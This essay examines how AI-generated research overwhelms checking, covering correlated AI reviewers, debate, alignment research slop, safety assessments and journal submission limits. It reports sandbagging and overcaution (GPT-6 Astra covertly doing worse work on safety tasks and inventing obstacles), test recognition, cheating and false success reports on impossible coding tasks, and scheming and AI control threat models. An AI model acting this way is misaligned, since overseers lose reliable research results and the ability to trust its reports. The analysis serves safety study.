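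Ten checkers with a correlation of 0.6 let more errors through than two independent ones. Their unanimous approval would look very reassuring.

Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for errors in real research papers, but there are signs it is well above zero. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers' scores correlated 0.49 with one another and only 0.15 with human scores. If misses were correlated to the same degree, two AI checkers would both miss 11.8% of errors, while an AI checker and a human would both miss 6.4%. That is a big assumption, since reviewers can also agree on a score because they are both right. But it fits the AAAI survey, whose respondents thought AI and human reviewers noticed different things.

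TheoPhysEval reports a few mistakes that different models shared. Without web access, models from three different companies calculated lengths in a problem that called for areas. All five systems failed the one problem that Astra got wrong, although that problem's wording was unusually tricky. Using models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent. The models have probably learned from much of the same text, so they may also share the assumptions of the field they are checking.

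Some peer reviews that look independent aren't. Baumann and colleagues analysed 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026. A detector had classed 21% of them as fully AI-generated. If those were spread at random and each paper had four reviews in total, about one paper in five would have at least two AI-generated reviews. When two reviewers of such a paper agree, the same model might have written both reviews.

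A bias in a widely used model affects every paper the model reviews, whereas a human reviewer's bias affects only the papers that person reads, and other reviewers may cancel it out. Baumann and colleagues add that one rewriting strategy can raise scores from several models at once. The easiest ways to make errors less correlated across reviews are to keep some human reviewers who haven't seen the AI review and to use a different kind of check, such as running the code.

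### Debate between AI systems

Researchers have also tried to make AI checkers look for what other checkers missed. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed one such method, called debate, in 2018. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge who knows less than they do, and each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

Suppose an analysis argues in 1,024 steps that the pregnancy programme works, and one of the steps is wrong. The critic says which half of the argument contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds the two sides are arguing about a single step, perhaps the assumption that studies 3 and 7 used different data. The judge can settle that by reading the two studies' methods sections, without checking the other 1,023 steps.

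Debate can help people who lack information that the debaters have. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people answered questions about a story they couldn't read. They were right 88% of the time after a debate between two models, compared with 60% with no debate or other help. The debaters could quote from the story, and people could see which quotations were genuine, so they could check part of the argument without relying on the debaters' honesty.

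The method fails if the critic can't find the mistake. A critic may have good reason to think a conclusion is wrong, such as a large trial that contradicts it, without knowing which step is flawed. If it must guess among 100 steps, it has a 1% chance of picking the flawed one. Otherwise the judge examines a sound step and sides with the wrong debater. The judge can't accept a claim that there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument. Beth Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after seeing it in debates between people.

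In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed rules under which the critic gives a probability for each part of the argument instead of having to find the flaw, and the other side can challenge any of those estimates. They proved that an honest debater can then win without needing far more computing power than a dishonest one. The proof assumes that tiny changes in the probabilities wouldn't reverse the conclusion, an assumption that may not hold for a long argument with many uncertain steps.

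The latest training results are encouraging, but they come from maths, where answers are easy to check. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, an AI critic recovered part of the accuracy lost by using a weak judge. In long-range strategy, a debate might narrow a disagreement to a single claim, such as how a rival government would respond, but the judge would still have no way to settle it.

### Would better AI be enough?

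Ma thinks better AI alone won't restore the balance between producing and checking, partly because progress helps producers more. A better generator lets one person turn out many more papers, while a better checker still has to be applied to each paper separately. Ma also argues that checking a complex claim is harder to split into parallel tasks than writing a plausible one.

AAAI's trial is evidence against part of this, since its system checked almost 23,000 papers at once. The computing was cheap enough to check far more. People still had to decide which criticisms were right, but that took less time than a full review. At ten minutes per AI review, judging them all would take one person about 3,800 hours.

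Accuracy is a more serious obstacle than cost. After a flood of bad submissions, the hypothetical journal's reviewers pass 240 sound papers and 1,940 unsound ones, so only 11% of the papers that pass are sound. If an AI checker then examined all of those papers, caught 64% of the unsound ones (the share of planted errors that AAAI's system caught), and never rejected a sound one, the figure would rise to 26%. To return to the 63% that the journal had before the flood, the checker would have to catch 93% of the unsound papers. Those papers have already fooled the reviewers, so they would be harder to catch if the checker tends to miss the same things the reviewers do.

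A system that catches 93% is plausible, given how fast models have improved. AAAI's 2025 checker already caught about 50% more errors than the same model did with a single instruction. Astra may already be accurate enough for physics calculations.

Ma's other reason is that some people will always use worse AI, or use good AI carelessly, because journals and employers reward plausible papers. A paper mill, for example, doesn't need the most reliable model. But authors don't choose the checker, and if a journal's checker can recognise unsound work, it doesn't matter which system wrote it. So this reason holds only while checkers are unreliable or authors can learn to get past them.

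Authors can learn to pass an AI checker by running a similar one themselves and revising until it accepts the paper. This removes real errors when the checker tests whether every reference exists and the code reproduces every figure, but it may only improve the wording when the checker judges whether the conclusion is convincing, as happened with the 25-cent rewrites. Ma's pessimism is therefore too broad for claims with an independent test, where better AI could well be enough. It is much more persuasive for claims that only somebody's judgement can settle, because authors can use the better checker too, to revise their papers until they pass.

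## AI safety research and philosophy, where errors may surface too late

An error that gets past every checker does less harm if events expose it while people can still correct it. A county that pays for useless text messages, for example, can stop paying. AI safety researchers may not get that chance, because an argument that a future AI system will be safe may not be fully tested until a company deploys the system, and if the argument is wrong, deployment could cause the harm. Philosophical errors may never be exposed, since no event could refute the view that people born in 500 years matter as much as people alive today.

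AI companies want to use AI for safety research anyway. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why in his April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* Alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, will fall behind if it depends on a few slow human researchers while AI greatly speeds up the building of more capable systems.

### A wrong solution that looks right

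In January 2025 the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued that convincing but wrong alignment research was a likelier route to disaster than deliberate deception by AI. Many other researchers were working on AI control, the attempt to get useful work safely from AI systems that may be scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing aims of their own. Wentworth considered 2% to 20% a sensible range for the chance that an early system, about as capable as a person, would scheme successfully. But he thought most of the danger lay later, with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. His typical disaster has four steps:

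1. A company builds an AI system that can greatly speed up research.
2. Its safety team asks the system how to align a superintelligence.
3. The system produces an answer that looks good but contains a flaw. The team misses it, because its experience is with weaker AI and it can't try the answer on a real superintelligence without risking the disaster it wants to prevent.
4. The company believes it has solved the problem and goes on to build the superintelligence.

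Nobody has to intend harm. In one variant, the AI system produces clever arguments that the team's favourite ideas will work. Wentworth didn't think that building up to superintelligence in smaller steps would avoid the problem, because each generation of AI would have to solve the alignment problem for the next.

The scenario shows that a disaster doesn't require scheming. It is weaker evidence that slop is the more likely cause, because Wentworth relied on his own judgement of the probabilities. Defenders of control research replied that scheming was plausible enough to deserve a large share of the effort. Another reader pointed out that AI systems might instead produce convincing evidence that racing to superintelligence is dangerous, which might make companies more careful.

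### Is "slop" just another name for weak AI?

Abram Demski, another safety researcher, found Wentworth's argument plausible and suggested in response that safety researchers should publish ideas for making AI less prone to slop, even if those ideas could also make AI more capable. Researchers often keep such ideas to themselves, but Demski reasoned that companies were racing ahead anyway and that an AI system that answers "I don't know" is much safer than one that argues persuasively for an inadequate plan. He described the proposal as conjectural.

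A critic replied that an AI system that produces slop just doesn't work very well. If its safety ideas sound good but fail, its ideas for building more powerful AI should fail too, so it would never help anyone build a superintelligence.

Demski answered that people can quickly test the immediate effects of an idea for improving AI, but not its long-term effects. Suppose an AI system gives a company 100 ideas for making models more capable and 100 for making them safe, and ten in each set are good. The company tries all the capability ideas and keeps the ten that work. It can't try out the safety ideas, so reviewers read them instead. If the reviewers approve all the good ideas and half of the bad ones, the company keeps 55 safety ideas, of which only 18% work.

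The critic also doubted that it matters whether AI systems give companies slop or admit that they can't solve alignment. Alignment may be harder than building a superintelligence, in which case companies will, either way, know how to build one before they know how to align it. Demski conceded that his proposal depends on companies paying some attention to such an admission. He agreed that sharing ideas that make AI more capable would be a mistake if companies would go ahead even when their own AI system advised against it.

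Wentworth's readers also objected that people could hardly say AI systems produce only slop once those systems solve long-standing problems in physics or biology, and that such capable systems might be expected to recognise slop in their own work. Wentworth replied that he expected real breakthroughs where people can check the answer and, at the same time, slop where they can't, because training rewards whatever evaluators approve.

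Later events have borne out the first half of that prediction. Demski complained in 2025 that AI-written proofs tended to assume what they were supposed to prove, and in November 2026 the groups that maintain Lean and its main library certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge had found with Claude. The evidence for the second half is thinner, and includes the two AI-written research papers that expert reviewers rejected. The objection therefore works against anyone who thinks AI produces only slop, but it works against Wentworth only if skill at checkable problems carries over to alignment, or if alignment research is mostly checkable.

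### How much safety research can people check?

Carlsmith thinks a large part of AI safety research is hard to check. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some work they only have to watch a number go up, such as a model's score at predicting text. In what he calls normal science, they also have to decide whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but they can test each interpretation by making predictions from it and running further experiments. In conceptual research, they can evaluate a claim only by thinking and arguing about it.

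Much alignment research is normal science. For example, researchers can train a model to have a hidden flaw and see whether a new method finds it. Carlsmith expects such work to be about as hard to evaluate as biology or physics, where people have a good record of reaching agreement. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to solve the evaluation problem, because they want AI to design products and look for cures for cancer. But Carlsmith warns that those solutions could arrive too late to help with safety.

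Conceptual alignment research includes proposing methods that nobody can test yet, working out how a future system might cause harm, and deciding what a body of evidence shows. People have a much weaker record of evaluating this kind of work than work whose results they can test, as the lasting disagreements in philosophy and politics suggest.

Researchers can judge a piece of work by how it was produced as well as by its content. They usually have good reason to believe that a colleague was trying to get an analysis right. They have less reason to believe this about an AI system, so they need other evidence about how it produces its work. They could study how its behaviour changes between tasks they can check and tasks they can't, or examine its internal workings. Both kinds of research rely on experiments, so AI systems good at experiments could help people decide how far to trust AI on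 conceptual questions.

Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that researchers can build AI as good as the top human alignment researchers without relying on major conceptual advances that nobody can test. But he names several other ways this could fail, including too little training data in such a young field, too little time and too little investment, and he considers the practical ones extremely serious. Even if every experiment is sound, someone still has to combine the results into a judgement about whether a system is safe.

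### Four reasons the final judgement could be wrong

Bowkis and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute, focus on that judgement. They imagine a company that uses each generation of AI agents to study the next. The agents and their human colleagues produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next generation isn't scheming. If that probability is high enough, the company deploys the new agents, which then help to assess their successors. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research aren't scheming, and argue that the assessment could still be badly wrong.

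Their first premise is that alignment research involves fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is unreliable. Researchers can't put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm and see what happens, so they measure something else and judge how much they can infer from it. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model faces a difficult or impossible task and can go beyond the target it has permission to work on. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the permitted target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did.

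The count is hard to interpret. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* criticises a similar test, in which Astra could cheat by taking an answer planted in the testing software. Astra never tried, but in about half of the runs its written reasoning discussed how it would be graded, so it may have behaved well because it recognised a test. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, which had early access to Astra, concluded that such awareness limited the usefulness of its own tests. Kumari writes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has the same worry about its models.

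The second premise is that training on people's approval has already discouraged the errors reviewers usually notice, so the remaining errors will be the ones they tend to miss. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. The testers could detect these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible. An agent that oversells an inconclusive safety experiment would be much harder to catch.

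Third, agents may make mistakes that people don't think to look for. An agent might store a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test could see the name. A human researcher probably wouldn't do this, so a reviewer might not check for it. A mistake in a measure of safety could also affect every later experiment that tries to improve the measured score. Other AI systems may find such mistakes more easily than human reviewers do, but if their training was similar to the agent's, they may miss the same ones.

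The fourth premise concerns cases where every paper is correct but the assessment is wrong because the people or agents who combined the papers misjudged how the papers depend on one another.

### Ten papers and one assumption

Suppose a safety team starts with even odds that a new model is scheming. The team receives ten papers, each reporting a test that the model passed. A model that isn't scheming passes each test 80% of the time and a scheming model passes 40% of the time, so each paper halves the odds of scheming. After ten papers the odds are 1 to 1,024, and the team puts the risk at about 0.1%.

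But the 40% figure depends on the model not recognising the tests. Suppose there is one chance in ten that it does recognise them, and that a scheming model would then pass all of them as often as an honest one. With *n* papers, the odds of scheming are now

0.9 × (1/2)ⁿ + 0.1 to 1.

| Papers, all reporting a pass | Risk if the papers are independent | Risk if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
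| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 3 | 11% | 18% |
| 5 | 3% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 100 | Almost zero | 9.1% |

After one paper, the risk is almost the same in both columns. After ten, the team that ignores the shared assumption underestimates the risk by a factor of about 90, even though no paper contains an error. Another 90 papers of the same kind would hardly change the true risk, but a single study that cut the chance that the model recognises the tests from 10% to 5% would lower it to 4.8%.

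This mistake is easier to make with AI, which can produce the hundred papers. They may also have more in common than a hundred papers by different people, since the agents writing them share training data and often an underlying model. Some shared assumptions, such as a common measuring technique, are easy to spot, but others may be so widely accepted in the field that no paper states them.

Bowkis and colleagues consider asking an agent to pick out the few most important papers, which would leave fewer connections to understand but require people to trust the agent's choice. Methods such as debate don't yet solve the problem either, because the hard part is recombining uncertain judgements that depend on one another. Engineers who write safety cases for other technologies have proposed using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that show which pieces of evidence depend on which. These would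 help only with connections people already know about.

The four premises also apply to human researchers, who, for example, please their reviewers and share assumptions. The claim that AI-written research would be worse is a prediction, and Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to test it. One team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team could try to find them with AI help. Researchers could also give agents problems that people solved only after the agents' training data ended, so the right answers are known.

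### A model that did worse work on safety tasks

In August 2026, OpenAI researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra sometimes added unnecessary preliminary steps to safety research, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that didn't exist. The behavior, which OpenAI reported in November, was neither an honest error nor clearly scheming. One project, a study of sabotage by AI models, made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model.

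OpenAI then gave Astra matched coding tasks. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* describes two versions of each task with the same technical content. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, making one version look like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the work in the safety versions and 16% in the others, as measured by a hidden checklist. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had shown almost no difference.

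| Runs included | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All | 6 |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without runs where Astra's written reasoning showed a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also without runs where the reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

OpenAI's simplest explanation is that Astra was too cautious. Safety researchers often ask for things that look harmful, such as training a model to evade its monitors, and Astra may have put less effort into such work instead of refusing it. Instructions to be careful widened the gap by half. The last row of the table also fits this explanation, although the runs with ethical doubts may have gone badly for other reasons. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding its abilities or strategically obstructing safety research, but it couldn't rule out motives that never appeared in the written reasoning.

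Commentators quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* disagree about how alarming the model's underperformance is. The OpenAI employee roon thinks the model was uncomfortable with the work, not plotting against it. Neel Nanda answers that an aligned model would have told the user it didn't want to help.

The motive matters less to a safety team that relies on the results. The team may drop a good method if an agent reports that it doesn't work, or trust a bad safeguard if an agent makes only a weak attempt to break it. OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect the behaviour. The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, and in some tests one of the graders used in that training rated covert underperformance higher than both an open refusal and full effort. OpenAI hasn't established that this grader caused the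 problem.

People did find it, however, after noticing that their projects were going badly. Trying a second model was an easy check because they could see whether it succeeded. A second model would help less with a conceptual question, because both models might return a plausible essay and there is no hidden checklist to show which one left more out.

The behaviour also seems to be rare in everyday use. Astra's reasoning showed it deciding to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of OpenAI employees' safety requests and 0.11% of their capabilities requests. These figures are probably too low, since most of the gap in the experiment remained after OpenAI removed runs with such reasoning. OpenAI's next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, according to the OpenAI safety document quoted in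 Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### Do today's safety assessments hold up?

Anthropic publishes something close to the overall safety assessment that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Its August 2026 report is 186 pages long and covers three kinds of catastrophic risk, as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines eight main claims to assess the risk that its models are misaligned.

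Anthropic concludes in its report that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". It judges that such misalignment is made unlikely by its experience with earlier models and by tests of the current ones, and somewhat unlikely by experiments with deliberately adversarial training and by how the current models were trained. The overall conclusion is stronger than any of these four judgments, which is reasonable if they would fail for different reasons. But if Anthropic's models have been recognising tests all along, the evidence from earlier models and the evidence from current tests could both be misleading, a possibility Anthropic lists among the report's limitations.

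Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that part of the report for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

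This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but made no redactions. The review is good evidence that outside experts can still judge a safety assessment, since they separated a believable conclusion from the inadequate argument for it. They could do so partly because they had a simpler argument for the conclusion, that the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. More capable models will weaken that argument, and people will then have to rely on the evidence that Jurkovic and colleagues found inadequate.

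METR similarly complained in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's previous report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI that automates research and development was very low.

METR then spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining the issue with far more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to METR's account, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, much of the evidence allowed several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

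That work was about how much AI speeds up AI research, which should be easier to measure than whether a model has hidden aims. If experts with internal data struggle to combine the evidence on AI speedup, they will probably struggle at least as much with hidden aims. Outsiders have even less to go on, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thinks is ideal.

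### Philosophy: more arguments than anyone can read

Safety researchers expect to learn eventually from events whether they were right, but philosophers can often test their claims only with further argument. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has worked on cryptography and AI safety, thinks fields such as philosophy and long-range strategy could make less progress with AI than they would have made without it.

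Dai argues that training AI requires large amounts of data or quick and cheap feedback, and both fields lack these. AI may therefore become better at producing plausible ideas and convincing people of them than at getting answers right. It could also persuade people that their own bad ideas are good. Philosophers would then spend time on mistaken arguments they would otherwise never have encountered, or become confident of conclusions they would otherwise have doubted. Dai points to reports of chatbots that flatter their users or feed their delusions, but nobody seems to have measured the effect on philosophy.

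Dai also worries about the number of arguments. A philosophical claim attracts objections, which attract replies, which attract further objections, so the debate branches like a tree. If every statement has three answers and the debate goes ten levels deep, the tree contains 88,573 statements. Reading them all at ten minutes each would take 14,762 hours, more than seven working years, while AI agents could write them very quickly.

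A reader can defend the original claim without reading the whole tree, because they have to consider every objection but need only one good reply to each. That leaves 727 statements, or about three weeks of reading. This saves time only if the reader knows which reply to choose, and people disagree about that. As Dai notes, philosophers who have read the same arguments often reach different conclusions. They also rely on intuition to decide which part of the tree deserves more work. An AI system with poor intuition could extend the wrong branches at length, and people with no time to check might just ask it for the answer.

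The value of AI advice on philosophy depends partly on who would otherwise be answering the question. One person who discussed this with Dai argued that Claude already reasons better about philosophy than the politicians and business leaders who will make the important decisions, even if it falls short of the best philosophers. Carlsmith judged in 2025 that the leading models were better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. A government that now takes no philosophical advice might do better with imperfect advice from AI. Dai worries that AI systems could give different answers to different people, so each leader might hear what suits them.

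Philosophers also had trouble telling sound arguments from plausible ones long before AI. They have disagreed for centuries, so they have less agreement to lose than doctors do, and part of what Dai fears may already be normal in philosophy. AI could still make things worse by weakening the evidence readers get from knowing that an expert chose every word.

Dai has also suggested that AI might do the opposite of what he fears and speed up philosophy and strategy much more than science and technology. Scientists have to wait for experimental results however fast they can think, while philosophers seemingly don't. An AI system that was good at philosophy could therefore work through decades' worth of objections and replies in an afternoon. But scientists also find their mistakes through experiments, and without that check philosophers would still have to decide whether to believe the AI's conclusions.

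## Rules and formats that shift the cost of checking

With AI, an author can write and submit a paper in an afternoon, and three reviewers may then spend a combined six hours on it. Journals, conferences and archives can change that balance without waiting for better AI checkers by accepting fewer papers, holding authors responsible for errors, or asking for work in a form that takes less time to check. These measures shift some of the burden from checkers to authors, including authors whose work is sound.

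### Limits on submissions

arXiv has tightened its rules several times since October 2025, when its computer science section stopped taking review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them. The server had been receiving hundreds of review articles a month and blamed language models for making them easy to produce, according to 404 Media. The rule leaves the checking to journals. It costs authors most when timing matters, since a position paper on a pending law may be out of date before a journal accepts it.

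Submissions kept growing anyway. In September 2026 arXiv received 40,363, nearly twice as many as two years earlier. Cutts (2026), in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*, puts the number of volunteer moderators at about 300, or about 135 submissions each. Since October 1, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions per calendar month and three papers under consideration at once. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the new limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and decides what to expect of authors who use AI. OSF Preprints, another server, went further in August 2025, pausing submissions indefinitely.

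arXiv's limit affects few people directly. Nee and colleagues found that only 0.49% of the authors who posted mathematics papers in the first eight months of 2026 had ten or more, and the new limit would have allowed 16. It could still help if a few people cause most of the trouble. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says they do, and that their low-quality papers can delay other people's by days or weeks, according to Gault (2026). But a joint paper counts only against the person who uploads it, as The Insider reports, so a team of five can still post ten papers a month.

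Many other venues now have limits. The table combines examples from Lawford's *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026), Arbuzov and colleagues, and the venues themselves.

| Venue | Limit per person |
|---|---|
| arXiv | 2 a month |
| American Journal of Political Science | 3 in any 12 months |
| Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory, from 2027 | 3 a year, of which editors may reject no more than 2 without review |
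| The Accounting Review | 8 in any 24 months |
| ICLR 2027 | 20 |
| CVPR 2027, a computer vision conference | 25 |

The American Journal of Political Science counts each submission toward every co-author's limit. Its *New AJPS Submission Cap Policy* (2026) reports that submissions had risen 19% in a year and that one person had sent six manuscripts in four months. The editors think the limit will do the journal almost no harm, because they know of nobody who published more than three articles there in any recent twelve months. But journals reject good papers too, so an author may need more than three submissions to publish even one. The limit could also hurt large laboratories whose director co-authors every paper, although each person may request one extra submission a year.

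Authors can get round such limits by changing who is listed on a paper. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) suggests that teams will mostly drop minor contributors' names instead of withholding papers. At ICLR 2025 one person was an author of 42 papers, but nobody was first author of more than seven. If a limit instead divides each paper's quota use among its co-authors, teams have a reason to add names. *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?* (2026) therefore proposes dividing only part of it and counting the rest in full against every author. If half is divided, a sole author uses one unit of their quota, and each author of a five-author paper uses 0.6. Adding names can never bring an author's use below 0.5, and everyone added uses some of their own quota.

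Arbuzov and colleagues simulated submission limits at a large AI conference. For 2027, ICLR lets authors who have never published at a major venue submit only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. In the simulation, this rule saved about 4% of reviewing hours. The newest authors made up 29% of all authors but led 76% of the papers it blocked, and those papers were about as good as the rest. A much stricter limit of two papers per lead author saved 24% of the hours but kept out about 6% of the best papers. Arbuzov and colleagues assumed that newcomers are as able as everyone else. If many new accounts belong to people submitting slop, ICLR's rule would work better than it did in the simulation.

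### Paying to submit, in money or in work

A submission fee discourages authors from submitting extra papers without capping the number. IJCAI, another AI conference, introduced a fee of $100 per submission for 2026, according to its *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025). It waived the fee for papers whose authors had no other submission and promised to spend the proceeds on its reviewers. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) argues that a fee would make it too expensive to flood a conference with automated papers, but concedes that the fee could keep out researchers with little funding.

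Lawford compares fees with quotas mathematically. Suppose every author has ten drafts, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and knows which are better. If authors submit everything, the average value of a submission is 0.5. If each may submit only two, they submit their best two and the average rises to 0.86. A fee that brings in the same number of papers raises the average slightly more, to 0.90, because an author with four excellent drafts can submit all four.

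But this assumes that the fee deters everyone equally. If it deters half of the authors 16% more than average and the other half 16% less, the quota does slightly better than the fee. The fee might instead deter half of them twice as strongly as the rest, perhaps because they have no grant to pay it from. In that case, once everyone has at least eight drafts, a fee high enough to keep the average at two papers per author stops that half from submitting anything.

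Quotas also use authors' knowledge of their own work by making them choose which papers to submit. Lawford cites a survey at a computer science conference where authors typically gave their papers a 70% chance of acceptance, though only about 25% were accepted. Yet when authors at ICML ranked their own papers, the rankings predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did. An author who hasn't checked any of ten AI-written drafts lacks this knowledge and may simply submit the two most convincing ones.

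Conferences can ask authors to review papers instead of charging them a fee. Several already ask authors to supply a reviewer with each submission, but about a fifth of ICLR's 2026 submissions came without one. Arbuzov and colleagues propose that every paper name one of its authors to do about 3.4 hours of reading, so that the supply of readers would grow with the number of papers. But people who are required to review may do it badly. ICML disqualified 497 papers in 2026 because their authors had broken its rules on AI use while reviewing other people's submissions (Choi, 2026, *ICML disqualifies 497 papers over AI misuse*).

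Funders can reduce the reward for publishing. South Africa's government pays a university about R130,000 for a single-authored article, and many universities pay their staff bonuses for publishing, according to Daily Maverick's *The varsity research subsidy game is up* (2026). One academic accounted for 663 publications in six years, or about two a week. Head Topics' *South Africa to cap academic research subsidy claims at three publication units* reports that from 2028 the government plans to limit each academic's claims to three units for journal papers, plus one book. Had that limit applied from 2020 to 2025, the University of Johannesburg's total would have fallen by about 14%, from 18,631 units to 16,069, and Walter Sisulu University's by about 25%, from 2,659 to 2,002.

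Academics could still publish as much as they liked, but the public would stop paying for all of it. Slop reports to the curl project almost disappeared after it stopped paying for reports, which suggests this approach can work, although AI tools were improving at the same time.

### Endorsements, bans and disclosure

arXiv used to let new authors in if they had an academic email address. Since January 2026 they have needed an endorsement from an established author, which is easy to get in a large department and hard for someone working alone. An endorsement is also evidence about the person rather than the paper, and a respected researcher can still upload something careless.

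In May, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. The ban requires "incontrovertible" evidence, such as references to papers that don't exist or, in an example from CERN Courier (2026), a leftover note from the model to fill in the real numbers. A moderator flags the paper, a section chair confirms the evidence, and the author can appeal, according to ETV Bharat (2026). After the ban, arXiv will accept the author's papers only if a journal or conference has accepted them first.

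This rule allows authors to use AI and punishes them only for failing to check what it wrote. It covers fake references, which are among the easiest errors to prove, but doesn't punish an author who cites real papers and misjudges what they show. Because arXiv holds every author responsible for the whole paper, the rule could also hurt co-authors who weren't careless themselves but never saw the final reference list.

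A ban works only if banned people can't return under another name, and some of curl's banned reporters did return that way. Many journals ask for an ORCID, a free identifier for researchers, but anyone with an email address can register one. Stricter checks, such as an identity document or a letter from a university, would stop more impostors but would also turn away some independent researchers.

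Disclosure rules require less of authors, and few have complied. In a 2026 study of journals' AI policies, Yongyuan He and Yi Bu found that only 76 of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 disclosed the use of AI. AI use had grown about as fast at journals with a policy as at journals without one. Disclosure has probably become more common since then. But the rule can still hurt honest authors most, because admitting to AI use may draw suspicion that silent authors avoid.

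### Why detecting AI doesn't settle whether a paper is right

Editors who don't trust authors to disclose AI use can run a detector. Early detectors were unreliable, and unfair to non-native English speakers. When Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven of them in 2023, the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English exam essays by non-native speakers. The best detectors, such as Pangram, are now much better. But if arXiv used a detector that wrongly flagged only one human-written paper in 1,000, it could still flag up to 40 of them in a month like September 2026.

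Even a perfect detector of AI writing can't establish whether a paper is sound, which is what readers care about. It would flag an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis even if a computer had verified the proof. Suppose a journal receives 500 human-written papers, of which 60% are sound, and 500 AI-written ones, of which 40% are. If it rejects everything written by AI, it removes 300 unsound papers and 200 sound ones. The sound share rises only from 50% to 60%, and 200 of the remaining 500 papers are still unsound. If AI-written papers became as reliable as human ones, knowing which papers were AI-written would no longer help the editor judge soundness.

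A detector can still be useful for screening as long as AI-written papers are worse on average. An editor could give flagged papers a closer look instead of rejecting them, so a careful author would lose some time but could still publish.

### How many audits would deter careless authors?

Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) quotes research integrity experts who support arXiv's ban but doubt that anyone can police it at scale. Random audits might make policing practical, because a journal doesn't have to check every paper if the penalty is large enough.

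Suppose a bad paper gains its author 1 if it gets through and costs the author 20 if an auditor catches it. The journal audits a share *a* of its papers, and an audit finds the fault with probability *d*. The author is then caught with probability *ad*, and expects to lose by submitting the paper if

20 × *ad* > 1 − *ad*, which means *a* > 1/(21*d*).

The table shows what share of papers a journal must audit and how long the audits would take for 1,000 papers. It assumes each audit takes 37.5 hours, the time it took to check the health officer's report.

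| Chance that an audit finds the fault | Share of papers to audit | Hours of auditing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.8% | 1,800 |
| 50% | 9.5% | 3,600 |
| 25% | 19% | 7,100 |
| 10% | 48% | 17,900 |
| Below 4.8% | Auditing every paper isn't enough | – |

Giving all 1,000 papers three ordinary two-hour reviews would take 6,000 hours. Audits therefore take much less time than reviewing everything if they always find the fault, but more if they find it in only a quarter of cases.

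The journal could instead raise the penalty to 100, in which case auditing 4% of papers would be enough even if audits found only a quarter of faults. But auditors in hard-to-check domains also condemn sound work. If they catch a bad paper with probability *d* and wrongly condemn a sound one with probability *f*, then at the audit rate that just deters bad papers, an honest author expects to lose a fraction *f*/*d* of what the paper is worth to them. With *d* at 25% and *f* at 5%, the expected loss is a fifth of the paper's worth. If experts disagree so much that they condemn sound and unsound papers equally often, honest authors have as much reason to stop submitting as careless ones.

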